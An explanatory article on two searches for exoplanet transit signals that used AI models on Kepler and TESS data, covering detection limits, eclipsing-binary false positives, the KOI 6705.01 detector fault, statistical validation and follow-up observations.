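Only Faisal reports that both stars are missing from the list of objects of interest, which is to be expected if neither was a Kepler target. KIC 5689121's size suggests that it is an M dwarf, a small, cool star of the most common type in the galaxy. Kepler's planners left most of these stars off the target list. Martínez-Palomera and colleagues count only about 3,700 M dwarfs among the targets and almost 27,500 more in the bonus light curves. If KIC 5689121 is an M dwarf and nothing else were known about it, the odds would be about seven to one that it was never a target.

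Planet candidates have been found among these neglected stars before. *Background exoplanet candidates in the original Kepler field* (2025) describes a search of the background pixels for pulsating stars and eclipsing binaries, with periods of up to about 90 days. The search also found seven planet candidates, all consistent with hot Jupiters, which are giant planets very close to their stars. The Kepler team had not listed these candidates. A signal's absence from the team's list is therefore weak evidence that it is new, since a candidate from an outside search may appear only in a paper. No press report cites an earlier publication about either of Bond's stars, but a proper check would cover such papers as well as the NASA Exoplanet Archive.

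It would also cover neighbouring stars. If a nearby star is a known eclipsing binary with a period of 13.8 days, or twice that, its light may have leaked into the light curve of KIC 5689121. Martínez-Palomera and colleagues found pairs of light curves in their catalogue that rose and fell together because of such leaks. They removed the fainter star of each pair, about 1 per cent of the data set, but warned that weaker leaks remain and advised users to examine the stars around any signal.

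### What Gajjar did

Bond sent his results to the SETI Institute, where Vishal Gajjar ran a search and found the same two signals. Gajjar said the first checks were encouraging and further observations would reveal more. Antipov (2026), in *Великая охота за новыми мирами*, reports that Gajjar thought Bond's program had picked out candidates that earlier searches could have missed. 송, citing Interesting Engineering, attributes a similar view about conventional methods to Gajjar.

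The second version gives the AI more credit than the evidence supports. If hardly anyone had searched these stars, an ordinary search might have found the signals too, and the credit belongs largely to the people who made the light curves. Running a standard box-fitting program on the same 100,000 stars would settle this. If it also finds the two signals, they were missed because too few people had looked.

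The reports are vague about details that affect how much the re-detection proves. Faisal writes that Gajjar ran his own search, while 凤凰网 writes that he independently reran the search, which could mean that he used Bond's program. A separately written program would be a far better test, because a bug in the folding or the smoothing would be unlikely to appear in both. The result also proves less if Gajjar already knew which stars and periods to look at. Finding a dip that repeats every 13.8 days in one named star is much easier than picking that star out of 100,000, and can be done with a weaker signal.

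Even on the least favourable reading, Gajjar's result makes it very unlikely that the language model invented a signal. A model can report a result that its program never produced, but an astronomer who opened the light curve would see at once that there was no dip. If Gajjar used his own code, a programming error is also unlikely. According to Tech Times, as 송 relays it, the agreement cannot rule out another object that produces a similar dip, because both searches used the same Kepler brightness measurements.

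The shared data limit the test in two further ways. First, if noise in the file happens to line up every 13.8 days, anyone who searches the file will find it. Second, the bonus catalogue includes a version of each light curve that has already been joined up and flattened for transit searches. If Bond and Gajjar both used it, they also shared any errors made in separating the stars or smoothing out slow changes. Gajjar could have avoided those errors by going back to the raw pixels, but the reports do not say whether he did.

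Several searches of a light curve can all find the same dip and attribute it to the wrong star, because the curve may combine light from two stars. KOI 770.01, one of the false positives that Martínez-Palomera and colleagues re-examined, had a depth of 2,211 ppm, close to the one worked out above for KIC 5689121, and repeated every 1.5 days. The dips came from a neighbouring star 1.36 arcseconds away, probably an eclipsing binary. This neighbour is 2.6 magnitudes fainter than the target, so it supplied about 8 per cent of the pair's combined light and had to dim by only about 2.6 per cent to produce the whole signal.

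So the re-detection should raise confidence, though perhaps not by much. As an invented example, suppose that out of every ten signals like Bond's, one is a planet, six are eclipsing binaries and three are software errors. Re-detection rules out the three errors and leaves one planet among seven signals, so the chance of a planet rises from 10 to about 14 per cent.

### Predicting the next transit

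New observations would avoid the problem of shared data. If another telescope detected the star dimming at the predicted time, that would rule out a fault in Kepler or a chance pattern in its noise. A telescope with sharper images could also show which star dims. Eclipsing binaries also dim at regular intervals, so astronomers would still need other tests to determine whether a planet causes the signal.

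The periods reported in the press are too coarse to predict transits today, more than 13 years after Kepler stopped observing the field. A period of 13.8 days could be anything from 13.75 to 13.85 days, and that error of up to 0.05 days adds up with every orbit. After 138 orbits, a little over five years, the prediction could be off by half a period, which is no better than a guess. For the 4.8-day signal, this takes less than eight months.

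The full data give a much better period, because the first and last transits are years apart. For n evenly spaced transits, a straight-line fit to their times gives approximately:

error in period = √12 × error in one transit time / n^1.5

error in prediction = error in period × orbits since the middle of the data

If each transit of KIC 5689121 can be timed to within 10 minutes, 98 transits give the period to within about two seconds. About 411 orbits passed between the middle of Kepler's observations, in May 2011, and OpenAI's post, so the predicted time of a transit at the date of the post would be uncertain by about 15 minutes. An observer who allows three times that uncertainty before and after the 2.7-hour transit needs a little over four hours, which fits into one night. With only 25 transits from a single year, the uncertainty grows to nearly two hours, and the observer needs 14 hours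 with the same margins, too long for one observatory on one night.

These figures assume that the transits come at equal intervals, but the gravity of a second planet can make them early or late. *Background exoplanet candidates in the original Kepler field* tested its seven candidates for such shifts and found none. The same test would be possible here if single transits are strong enough to time.

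TESS has observed the Kepler field since Kepler did. *ExoVetter and a TESS Exoplanet Transit Search of Kepler Stars* lists four TESS runs of roughly 27 days each that overlapped the field, and uses TESS light curves for stars as faint as about 16th magnitude. It drew on 324,530 light curves for 185,422 stars, fewer than two per star, so a signal with a 13.8-day period would show three or four transits for a typical star. TESS's cameras also collect only about a ninetieth of the light that Kepler did, which makes the noise at least nine times higher. Together, these limits would reduce a 100-sigma signal in the full Kepler data to about 2 sigma in TESS data. Not seeing the dips with TESS would therefore be weak evidence against them, and a useful check of either star probably needs a larger telescope.

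## Ethan Byrd's search of TESS data with Astra

Ethan Byrd's start-up, Primitive, builds email infrastructure. On its page about the company, the start-up investor Y Combinator describes the product as communication infrastructure for autonomous AI agents. Byrd earlier founded Actual AI and worked as an engineer at Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Facebook and Google. The press reports don't name the other AI models he tried before settling on Astra, or say why he chose it.

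Byrd designed the searches himself. According to 凤凰网, he had Astra read the published methods for finding transits, write the search software, and make the first checks on the signals. The data on the 19 million stars came from TESS and other public archives that the reports don't identify.

Astra almost certainly did not read all those light curves itself. A light curve from one 27-day TESS run, with a measurement every half hour, contains about 1,300 numbers. Language models process text in fragments called tokens. If each number takes four tokens, one light curve takes about 5,200 tokens and 19 million light curves take nearly 100 billion. The software developer Willison (2026) gives the price of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, as $10 per million input tokens. Reading every light curve once would have cost nearly a million dollars.

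An ordinary search program can do this part of the work with little computing time. For periods from 1 to 13.5 days, the rule of thumb gives about 5,900 trial periods per star. A processor handling a billion points a second could fold all 19 million light curves in under two days. Folding Bond's 100,000 light curves at the same speed would take four weeks, because a full Kepler light curve has over 50 times as many points and needs over 50 times as many trial periods. If Astra judged any light curves directly, it probably did so at the end, after the software had picked out signals. Reading 10,000 of those signals would cost about $520.

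### A broad search and a habitable-zone search

One of Byrd's two searches looked for planet candidates of any kind. The other was limited to the habitable zone, where a planet with a suitable atmosphere could have liquid water on its surface. For the Sun, common estimates put the zone at roughly 0.95 to 1.7 times the Earth's distance, which corresponds to orbits of about 340 to 810 days. Dimmer stars have closer habitable zones. The distance at which a planet receives as much light as the Earth does is

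distance = √(star's light output)

with the distance in units of the Earth–Sun distance and the light output in units of the Sun's. Kepler's third law then gives the length of the orbit. The table assumes that each star's mass and radius are equal in solar units, and that the three small stars have surface temperatures of 3,700, 3,200 and 2,800 kelvin.

| Star's mass (Sun = 1) | Orbit with as much light as the Earth gets | Transits in one 27-day run | Depth for an Earth-sized planet |
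|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 days | usually none | 84 ppm |
| 0.5 | 48 days | none or one | 336 ppm |
| 0.2 | 12.5 days | two or three | 2,100 ppm |
| 0.1 | 4.2 days | six or seven | 8,400 ppm |

So a single run is long enough only for very small stars, which are also very faint. The smallest star in the table gives off less than a thousandth of the Sun's light. Where TESS's strips overlap and coverage lasts up to a year, the search could also include stars of about half the Sun's mass. Even so, most of the 19 million stars were probably of little use for this search. The reports don't give the number of stars Byrd searched or the number of candidates the search produced.

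The orbital period at the outer edge of the Sun's habitable zone is only about 2.4 times the period at the inner edge. A program that searches such a narrow range for each star is less likely to turn up a convincing dip that is due to chance, but it needs the star's true brightness to choose the range. If a catalogue lists a distant giant as a nearby dwarf, the program will search the wrong periods.

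### The 49 candidates

Byrd sent one of the strongest of his 49 candidates to researchers on the TESS mission, who plan to examine it more closely, according to TecStudio's *OpenAI Codex e GPT-6.2 Astra ajudam astrônomos a encontrar sinais de exoplanetas* (2026). He is preparing to send two more, and the search is still running.

The first pass produced one candidate for every 390,000 stars. This rate isn't comparable to that of Bond's program, which flagged one signal for every 500 stars, because Byrd's 49 candidates had already passed Astra's first checks, and nobody has reported how many signals those checks removed. The T16 project, a machine-learning search of TESS data, is a closer comparison. It found 10,091 candidates among more than 50 million stars, according to Eos' *Astronomers find 10000 potential new exoplanets*. At that rate, Byrd would have found a few thousand. He may have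 set much stricter limits, missed many more planets, or left out signals that were already on someone else's list.

### Which version of Astra?

TecStudio says Byrd used GPT-6.2 Astra to find the 49 candidates, but the dates make this unlikely. Faisal reports that Byrd announced the candidates on the social network X on 24 October, a month before OpenAI's post. GPT-6.2 Astra became available to programmers on 17 November, according to 日本時事新聞. Byrd could have used it for the first pass only if he had early access, which no report suggests.

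GPT-6 Astra fits the dates much better. Willison noted that OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to paying users. That left about seven weeks before the announcement on X. TecStudio may have assumed that Byrd used the newest version.

Only Faisal, who writes for a small technology site, mentions the October announcement, so its date is somewhat uncertain. Even without that date, Byrd seems unlikely to have used GPT-6.2 Astra for this work, because he would have had one week to write the software, search 19 million stars, check the signals and submit a candidate before OpenAI's post appeared. He may well have switched to the newer model since then, as the search is continuing.

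The version of Astra matters most to someone who wants to repeat the work from the beginning by giving a model the same instructions. If Byrd publishes the program that Astra wrote, others can run it on the same light curves without Astra. They would still need to know the version if Byrd also used Astra to choose which signals to keep.

### Why TESS data are difficult

TESS's main goal was to find small planets around bright stars near the Sun, so that other telescopes could study the planets in detail, according to eoPortal's *TESS (Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite)*. The mission planned to monitor more than 200,000 stars in two years. Byrd's search covered about 95 times as many, so most of his stars must not have been among the mission's main targets.

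TESS's large pixels cause the most trouble. A program usually measures a star by adding up several pixels, and a block of three by three TESS pixels covers about 1.1 square arcminutes. The Gaia catalogue has roughly 1.8 billion sources across the whole sky, an average of about 13 per block, with many more near the Milky Way. A block of nine Kepler pixels would contain half a source on average.

Most of these neighbours are very faint, but a faint eclipsing binary can still imitate a planet. In the combined light, its eclipse appears with a depth of

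observed depth = depth of the eclipse × neighbour's share of the light

A neighbour 8 magnitudes fainter than the target star supplies about 0.06 per cent of the light. If it loses half its light in an eclipse, the target appears to dim by about 315 ppm, as it would if a planet nearly twice as wide as the Earth crossed a Sun-like star. A neighbour 5 magnitudes fainter supplies 1 per cent of the light, and the same eclipse would produce a dip of about 5,000 ppm, which would suggest a planet almost eight times as wide as the Earth.

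The images can sometimes reveal the mistake. When a neighbour dims, the centre of the combined light moves slightly away from it, by approximately

shift = observed depth × distance to the neighbour

For the 5,000 ppm dip and a neighbour 20 arcseconds away, the shift is 0.1 arcseconds, or about 1/210 of a TESS pixel. Astronomers can measure such a shift if the star is bright enough. For the 315 ppm dip, the shift is only about 1/3,300 of a pixel. Wanderers, the volunteer project that also uses AI agents on TESS data, does a pixel check of this kind before passing a signal to its agents. Its pilot screened 301 single dips, examined the pixels for 23 of them, and kept none. The reports on Byrd's search don't say whether Astra's first checks included the images.

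Short runs make it harder to establish a period, since many planets transit only once or twice in 27 days. Combining runs from different years helps, but long gaps leave the period ambiguous. If a star dims once in the middle of one run and once in the middle of another 730 days later, the period could be 730 days, 365 days, 243 days, and so on down to about 13.5 days. A shorter period would have produced another dip within the runs. That leaves 54 possible periods, and a search program may pick the wrong one.

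TESS orbits the Earth every 13.7 days and interrupts its observations to send data back, so most runs have a gap in the middle. Stray light from the Earth and Moon also varies with the orbit. A dip that repeats about every 13.7 days therefore needs extra care.

The faintness of the stars limited how small a planet Byrd could have found. Scaling up Kepler's noise to allow for TESS's smaller cameras gives noise of at least 285 ppm over 6.5 hours for a 12th-magnitude star. A 15th-magnitude star provides about a sixteenth of the light, so its noise is at least 1,140 ppm over 6.5 hours, or about 1,700 ppm over a three-hour transit. The glow of the background sky adds more noise.

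A planet as wide as Jupiter would dim a Sun-like star by 1 per cent, or 10,000 ppm, and would reach about 6 sigma in each transit, so three transits would be enough for a strong signal. A planet the size of Neptune would reach only about 0.7 sigma per transit and would need roughly 90 transits. Byrd can therefore find little except giant candidates around faint Sun-like stars. Brown dwarfs, which are between planets and stars in mass, and the smallest stars are also about as wide as Jupiter, so the depth of the dip cannot distinguish them from giant planets.

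### What 19 million stars do to the detection limit

Byrd searched 190 times as many stars as Bond, so random noise had more chances to look like a planet. At the Kepler team's figure of 17 million tests per star, his 19 million stars would need 323 trillion tests. Limiting the whole survey to one expected false alarm would require a false-alarm probability of 1 in 323 trillion, or 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, per test. If the noise follows a bell curve, that means a detection threshold of 7.8 sigma, compared with Kepler's 7.1.

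If each of the 19 million stars needed 17 million tests, the figure for four years of Kepler data, the old limit of 7.1 sigma would let through about 200 false alarms, four times the number of candidates on Byrd's list. The number of tests increases roughly in proportion to the length of the data, because longer data require finer steps between trial periods. A single 27-day run would need only about 310,000 tests per star, or about 6 trillion for all 19 million stars. A limit of 7.3 sigma would then be enough, and a limit of 7.1 would let through about four false alarms.

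The right limit for Byrd's search is probably between 7.3 and 7.8 sigma, depending on how many runs he combined for each star. Raising the limit from 7.1 to 7.8 would make the search only slightly less sensitive, since a dip would have to be about 10 per cent deeper to pass, which means a planet about 5 per cent wider.

Both calculations assume well-behaved noise, but stray light and changes in pointing make that assumption as doubtful for TESS as it was for Kepler. Raising the limit also doesn't help with eclipsing binaries, because their dips are real. Their number grows in proportion to the number of stars searched. A little over 1 per cent of Kepler's target stars were eclipsing binaries. At 1 per cent, Byrd's 19 million stars would include 190,000. Suppose that half of them have orbits short enough to show up in his data. If his checks wrongly accepted one in 2,000 of those, they would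 account for about 48 candidates, nearly the whole list. This calculation somewhat overstates the risk, because many eclipsing binaries have dips far too deep for a planet and are easy to reject. Even so, a search of this size needs very accurate checks.

### Submitting a candidate to the TESS project

Anyone can propose a TESS candidate, usually on ExoFOP, a public website where astronomers share observations of possible planets. The NASA Exoplanet Science Institute runs the site at the California Institute of Technology. A registered user enters the star's number in the TESS Input Catalog, the period of the signal, the time of one transit, and the depth and duration of the dip. The user can also add plots and notes to help others judge the signal.

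The signal then appears on a public list as a community TESS object of interest. This status means that someone outside the project has proposed the signal as a possible planet, but the TESS team has not necessarily accepted it.

The team keeps its own list, the TESS objects of interest. Before adding a community signal, its members check the light curve and the images for signs of an eclipsing binary, a blended neighbour or an instrument fault. If the signal passes, they add it under a new number. Being on the list matters because astronomers who make follow-up observations for TESS choose most of their targets from it, and time on large telescopes is scarce. Signals on the list are still only candidates, and many later turn out to be false positives.

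It is unclear how far Byrd's candidate has progressed in this process. 凤凰网 describes it as queued for analysis by the TESS team. No report says whether Byrd entered it on ExoFOP or sent it directly to the researchers, and none gives the star's number, so outsiders cannot look it up.

The review will also provide little evidence about the other 48 signals. Byrd submitted one of his strongest signals first, which is a sensible use of the reviewers' time, but a strong signal is more likely than a weak one to pass review. Most of the others could be false even if this one is a planet. If it turns out to be an eclipsing binary, the others would be more doubtful, since Byrd and Astra presumably had more data to judge it by than they had for the weaker signals.

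### What Byrd has not published

Faisal writes that Byrd has promised a paper and a data release that would let other researchers rerun the search. Byrd has not yet published the list of 49 stars or the rules he and Astra used to choose them.

The rules matter because the calculation of the detection limit holds only if Byrd fixed the limit before he saw the results. Suppose he began at 8 sigma, found few candidates, and then tried lower limits and different ways of smoothing the data until the list looked promising. Each attempt would have added another chance of mistaking noise for a candidate, so he could no longer expect only one false alarm at a final limit of 7.3 sigma. An AI model makes this easier to do accidentally, because it can write and run a dozen versions of a search in an afternoon. A record of every version Astra tried would help other researchers account for the extra false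 alarms.

The press also has not reported error rates for Byrd's search. It has not reported how many of TESS's 1,027 confirmed planets orbit the 19 million stars he searched, or how many of those planets his program found.

Byrd also has not published a comparison with existing lists of candidates. The TESS project's own catalogue for its first two years contains more than 2,200 candidates, according to MIT Physics' *Space Telescope Delivers the Goods*, and other groups have published many more. Comparing 49 star numbers and periods with these lists would take a few hours at most. A match would mean that a candidate was not new, but it would also show that Byrd's program could find signals that experienced astronomers had identified. He should also check each star and its neighbours against catalogues of eclipsing binaries, because a match there would probably rule the candidate out.

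## How a signal is tested and confirmed as a planet

If no catalogue explains a signal, astronomers first look for signs of a false positive in the light curve and images. If they find none, they either calculate that a planet is far more probable than any other explanation or measure the mass of the object crossing the star. The NASA Exoplanet Archive accepts either kind of published evidence for a confirmed planet. According to 송, OpenAI expects this process to take months or years for Bond's two Kepler signals.

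### Eclipsing binaries

When two stars orbit each other edge-on, each usually passes in front of the other once per orbit, so the light curve has two dips per orbit. If one star's surface is brighter than the other's, the two dips differ in depth. A search program that expects one dip per orbit may settle on half the true period and fold both kinds together. Vetting programs therefore average the odd-numbered and even-numbered dips separately and compare them:

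significance = difference in depth / √(error of odd depth² + error of even depth²)

For example, a binary's dips might alternate between 2,000 and 1,800 ppm, with noise of 150 ppm over one dip. With 49 dips of each kind, the error of each average is 150/√49 = 21 ppm, and the difference between the averages is 6.6 sigma. With only three dips in total, as in many single TESS runs, the difference is 1.1 sigma and the binary passes the test.

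If one star is much dimmer than the other, the program is more likely to find the right period. The second dip, or secondary eclipse, is then shallow and falls between the main dips. Planets have secondary eclipses too, when the star hides the light they reflect and the heat they give off, but these are tiny. The planet proposed for KIC 5689121 could reflect at most about 1 ppm of its star's light, so a clear secondary eclipse there would mean a second star.

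Some binaries have no visible secondary eclipse. *SOPHIE velocimetry of Kepler transit candidates VII* (2012) describes two from the Kepler team's list of objects of interest (KOIs). The companion in KOI-607.01 has about a tenth of the Sun's mass, but the light curve has no significant dip halfway between transits. KOI-698.01 is consistent with two stars on an elongated orbit, tilted so that only one eclipse is visible from Earth.

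The shape of the dip also helps. When an object crosses the middle of a star, the time it takes to move fully onto the disc, as a fraction of the whole transit, is

object's radius / (star's radius + object's radius)

A planet a twentieth as wide as its star takes about 5 per cent of the transit to move onto the star's disc and another 5 per cent to move off, so the dip in brightness has a long, nearly flat bottom. A star half as wide as the one it crosses takes 33 per cent each way, so its dip looks more like a V. If one star only grazes the other, the flat part disappears. *An Efficient Automated Validation Procedure for Exoplanet Transit Candidates* (2012) gives KOI 552.01, a Jupiter-sized candidate that astronomers already knew was not a planet, a 90 per cent chance of being a false positive without using follow-up observations. A V shape suggests a false positive but doesn't prove one,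 because a planet can also graze its star and half-hour measurements blur the sides of a short dip.

Finally, the length of the dip depends on the density of the star. For a circular orbit and a crossing through the middle, Kepler's third law gives

star's density = 3 × period / (π² × G × duration³)

where G is the gravitational constant. Because the duration is cubed, a dip twice as long as expected implies a star only an eighth as dense. *They are Small Worlds After All* (2015) used this to help reject KOI 4948.01, whose dips implied a density of 1.8 grams per cubic centimetre. That is close to the Sun's density and far too low for the red dwarf that was supposed to be dimming.

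### A binary in the background

An eclipsing binary can also lie far behind the target and share its pixels. Suppose that it supplies 0.4 per cent of the combined light and loses half of that in each eclipse:

0.5 × 0.004 = 0.002

The target then appears to dim by 0.2 per cent. If the target were half as wide as the Sun, this would look like a planet about 2.4 times as wide as the Earth. If it were a Sun-like star, the planet would seem nearly five times as wide as the Earth. The binary would be six magnitudes fainter than the target and easy to overlook.

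The same dilution hides the usual signs of a binary. In the example above, if every second eclipse removes 45 per cent of the binary's light instead of half, the target's dips alternate between 2,000 and 1,800 ppm. That difference would be obvious in the binary's own light curve, but takes dozens of dips to detect in the target's.

The shift in the centre of light can still reveal the binary. If the binary is 3 arcseconds from the target, the shift is 0.006 arcseconds, about 1/660 of a Kepler pixel, and astronomers can measure it by averaging over many dips. They can also subtract an image taken during a dip from one taken just before or after. Stars of steady brightness cancel out, leaving a spot of light at the position of the star that dimmed. In *They are Small Worlds After All*, this spot for KOI 5346.01 was about 11 arcseconds from the supposed host. Another signal came from only 2.7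 arcseconds from its supposed host, where an infrared image shows a faint source.

Astronomers can also compare the depth of the dip in several colours. A planet blocks nearly the same share of red and blue light, but if the dip comes from a binary whose stars differ in temperature, its depth usually changes with colour. The result can be inconclusive for a faint target. *Vetting Kepler Planet Candidates in the Sub-Jovian Desert with Multi-Band Photometry* (2015) found a colour difference of only 1.5 sigma for KOI 531.01, a possible giant planet around a red dwarf, and did not determine whether it was a planet.

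### Faults in the telescope

Some dips come from the telescope itself. Faisal mentions temperature changes on board as one cause. On TESS, stray light and the brief thruster firings that slow the spacecraft's reaction wheels can also cause dips.

Such disturbances tend to affect many stars at once, so astronomers count how many stars dip at each moment. If a search finds 5,000 unrelated signals that each repeat every ten days, about ten dips should begin in any given half-hour, give or take three. If 50 begin together, the telescope is almost certainly the cause. In *COUNTESS I*, Hotnisky, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) made this count for their survey of TESS data. They found suspicious moments in six of the 27-day runs, removed the measurements from those times and searched again. Bond and Byrd have both searched enough stars to do the same.

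Counting doesn't catch a fault that affects only a few stars in one part of the detector. Some of these faults copy the eclipses of a binary star into the light curve of a star far from it, as probably happened with KOI 6705.01.

### KOI 6705.01

A red dwarf about 230 light-years away seemed to dim by 60 ppm every 0.995 days. The star is 0.31 times as wide as the Sun, so a planet causing such shallow dips would be about the size of the Moon. That would have made it one of the smallest planets ever found. Gaidos, Mann and Ansdell (2015) investigated the signal in *The Enigmatic and Ephemeral M Dwarf System KOI 6705*.

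They found the same dips with their own analysis, in both the corrected and the uncorrected brightness measurements, so the Kepler team's software had not created the signal.

But the dips lasted three to four hours, although a planet on a circular one-day orbit should cross such a small star in about 45 minutes. By the density formula above, a four-hour dip implies a star about a tenth as dense as the Sun, but the spectra indicated a star about ten times as dense as the Sun. A planet on a very elongated orbit could move slowly enough during its transit to cause such a long dip. But when it was closest to the star, it would pass through it or come so near that tides would tear the planet apart, unless the planet was denser than iron or unusually strong.

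The dips were also undetectable in Kepler's first two years and then deepened until the mission ended, which a planet would be very unlikely to cause.

Gaidos and colleagues next looked for a background star that could explain the signal. The red dwarf moves about a fifth of an arcsecond across the sky each year, so by the time of the Kepler mission it was about 12 arcseconds from its 1951 position. A photographic plate from 1951 shows no star where the dwarf was during the mission. Sharp infrared images from the Keck telescope in Hawaii showed no neighbouring star either. The group combined the images with a model of the stars in that direction and estimated the chance of such a background star at about 1 in 33,000.

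The group still had to check whether light from stars farther from the target could have reached the wrong pixels. Five sources within an arcminute were bright enough for their scattered light to do this. Kepler had observed two of them without finding a signal, one was a galaxy, and the group found evidence against the other two. The group also ruled out a reflection from the opposite side of the telescope's field and found no star positioned to cause interference between the detector's electronic channels.

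The last possibility was a fault in reading out the detector. The electronics move the charge in each pixel along its column to the edge of the chip. Damaged pixels can hold back some of the charge and release it late, so that light from one star ends up in the measurement of another in the same column. The group found nine stars that could have affected the red dwarf's measurement in this way. Four of them could have done so in every telescope position for which the group had data.

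None of the nine stars was a Kepler target, so they had no light curves. But Kepler occasionally saved an image of its whole field, and two of these were taken within minutes of a predicted dip. KIC 6503213 was about 30 per cent fainter in both than in images taken several hours outside a dip. The other three stars that always shared the red dwarf's column did not change in brightness. The two eclipses of KIC 6503213 had similar depths and were an odd number of 0.995-day intervals apart, which suggests that it is a pair of similar stars with a 1.99-day orbit. The pair lies 16.5 arcminutes from the red dwarf, more than half the width of the full Moon. Radiation gradually damages detectors in space, which would explain why the dips grew.

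Gaidos and colleagues concluded that this binary was the most likely cause, though they could not fully exclude a cloud of dust around the red dwarf. The 1-in-33,000 result was strong evidence against a background star, but anyone who had inferred a planet from it would have been wrong. The complete images also helped only by luck, because most transits are so short, compared with the time between them, that such an image would miss them.

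### Statistical validation

A signal that passes all these tests may still be false. To validate it statistically, astronomers calculate how likely it is to come from a planet rather than from one of the remaining explanations. For TESS signals, they often use TRICERATOPS, a program introduced in *Vetting of 384 TESS Objects of Interest with TRICERATOPS* (2020).

The program considers a planet crossing the target, an eclipsing companion of the target, and planets or binaries that involve an unseen companion or a background star. It repeats the exercise for every catalogued neighbour bright enough to cause the dip. *VaTEST II* (2023) describes how it combines two numbers for each explanation. The prior measures how common such an arrangement is, and the likelihood measures how well it reproduces the light curve:

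probability = (prior × likelihood) / sum of (prior × likelihood) for all explanations

*Assessing the Impact of High-Resolution Imaging on Statistical Validation* (Collier, Giacalone and colleagues, 2026) states that the priors come from measurements of how often planets and binary stars occur. As an invented example, suppose a planet of the right size has a prior of 1 in 100, while a background binary has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and half the planet's likelihood. The chance of a false positive is then 0.5 per cent. For a rarer type of planet, with a prior of 1 in 1,000, the same light curve would give a false positive chance of nearly 5 per cent.

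TRICERATOPS calculates two probabilities. The false-positive probability is the chance that anything other than a planet crossing the target star caused the dips. The nearby false-positive probability is the chance that the dips came from a catalogued neighbouring star. Astronomers commonly require the first to be below 1.5 per cent and the second below 0.1 per cent, although *Three short-period Earth-sized planets around M dwarfs discovered by TESS* (2024) gives 1 per cent as the usual limit for the first. Because the program samples possibilities at random, its results vary from run to run. *Validation and Physical Characterization of Seven TESS Exoplanets* (2026) therefore averages 20 runs for each candidate.

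These probabilities depend on the data and the assumptions behind them. For KOI 531.01, one calculation gave a false-positive probability of 99 per cent, and a later one that used all of Kepler's data gave 48 per cent. According to *A systematic validation of hot Neptunes in TESS data* (2022), TRICERATOPS treats a planet's size and its period as independent. Neptune-sized planets are scarce on orbits shorter than about four days, so the program can overestimate the probability of such a planet. The paper also describes the program as reliable for measurements taken every two minutes, but not for those taken every 10 or 30 minutes. TRICERATOPS compares only astronomical explanations, so it cannot estimate the chance that noise or a telescope fault caused the dips.

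An older program, vespa, correctly classified KOI 6705.01 as a false positive. *False positive probabilities for all Kepler Objects of Interest* (2016) reports vespa's false-positive probability for the signal as 1, although the program did not identify the detector fault. The paper also validated 1,284 Kepler planets at once. Each could have a false-positive probability of up to 1 per cent, so up to about 13 of them could be false even if every calculation was correct.

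A signal is much more likely to be a planet if its star has other signals, because planets often come in groups and false positives rarely share a star by chance. If 1,000 false positives were scattered at random among 200,000 stars, only two or three stars would have two of them. Collier and colleagues note that astronomers used this argument to validate 851 more Kepler planets.

Some validated planets have turned out to be stars. *Revisiting Kepler Transiting Systems* (2022) withdrew Kepler-854 b, Kepler-840 b and Kepler-699 b after better measurements showed that their host stars were larger than astronomers had thought, which meant all three objects were too large to be planets. For Kepler-854 b, small changes in brightness over the whole orbit also pointed to a mass too high for a planet. A fourth validated planet, Kepler-747 b, is suspiciously large for a planet that receives so much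 light.

Giant candidates are especially hard to validate because brown dwarfs and the smallest stars can be mistaken for giant planets. For this reason, *The TASSIE Program. II* (2026) did not call one giant candidate validated, even though it found a very low false-positive probability. *Two Validated Planets and 179 Candidates* (2026), a search of faint TESS stars, had the same difficulty with many of its candidates. Most of Byrd's candidates around faint Sun-like stars probably have this problem too.

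### Follow-up observations

Astronomers can easily recognise a separate background binary by observing the next predicted transit with a telescope that takes sharper images. In the dilution example, the target seemed to dim by 0.2 per cent, but images that separate the stars would show the fainter one losing half its light. Even a modest telescope can detect that drop if the binary isn't too faint, so this kind of false positive can be much easier to identify than a real planet is to confirm.

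To look for closer neighbours, astronomers use adaptive optics, which corrects the air's blurring with a flexible mirror, or combine many very short exposures. They then calculate a contrast curve, which gives the faintest companion detectable at each distance from the star. The Keck images of KOI 6705's star could reveal a companion up to 5.6 magnitudes fainter than the star at 0.15 arcseconds, and up to 8.6 magnitudes fainter at 1.5 arcseconds. The binary in the dilution example, six magnitudes fainter than its target, would have been visible at 1.5 arcseconds but not quite at 0.15, if its colour was similar to the target's.

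To measure how much these images matter, Collier and colleagues calculated false-positive probabilities for 264 TESS candidates with and without them. Of the 68 validated planets with images, 72 per cent would have failed without them. These included every planet less than 1.7 times as wide as the Earth, but only a third of those more than four times as wide. All the planets in *Validation and Physical Characterization of Seven TESS Exoplanets* passed without images, but a small candidate whose star is too faint for sharp images may never pass.

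The strongest evidence usually comes from radial velocity. As the star wobbles towards and away from us, its spectrum shifts slightly. For a circular orbit seen edge-on, the star's speed is

speed = 0.09 m/s × planet's mass / (period^⅓ × star's mass^⅔)

with the planet's mass in Earth masses, the period in years and the star's mass in solar masses. The Earth moves the Sun at 9 centimetres a second. The companion in KOI-607.01 moves its star at 13.45 kilometres a second, and two measurements were enough to reveal that it was a small star. Astronomers already knew the period and the times of the dips, so they could measure the star when its speeds differed most. With this method, *SOPHIE velocimetry of Kepler transit candidates VII* found that 35 per cent of Kepler's giant candidates on close orbits were false.

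Small planets need far more work. Hotnisky and colleagues expect two planets they validated to move their stars at about 3.8 and 3.0 metres a second, assuming typical masses for planets of their sizes. With measurements spread evenly over the orbit, the error in such a speed is approximately

error in speed = error of one measurement × √(2 / number of measurements)

If each measurement is uncertain by 3 metres a second, a 5-sigma result for a speed of 3 metres a second takes 50 measurements. On a bright star, each measurement might take 20 minutes, for a total of about 17 hours. A star five magnitudes fainter is a hundredth as bright, so the same precision takes a hundred times as long. That is about 1,700 hours, or more than 200 eight-hour nights, for one planet.

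Astronomers can measure the masses of giant planets around fainter stars. A planet of Jupiter's mass on a five-day orbit moves a Sun-like star at about 120 metres a second, which they can detect with much less precise measurements. They can then combine the mass with the planet's radius to calculate its density and judge whether it is mostly rock or gas.

### What vetting removed in the COUNTESS survey

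COUNTESS, the survey by Hotnisky and colleagues, covered stars within 12 degrees of the northern ecliptic pole, one of the two points around which TESS's strips overlap. The group selected about 391,000 suitable stars from several million catalogue entries, and 26,114 of them had light curves from NASA's TESS processing centre. Half of those 26,114 had at least 22 runs of data, many times more than a typical TESS star has.

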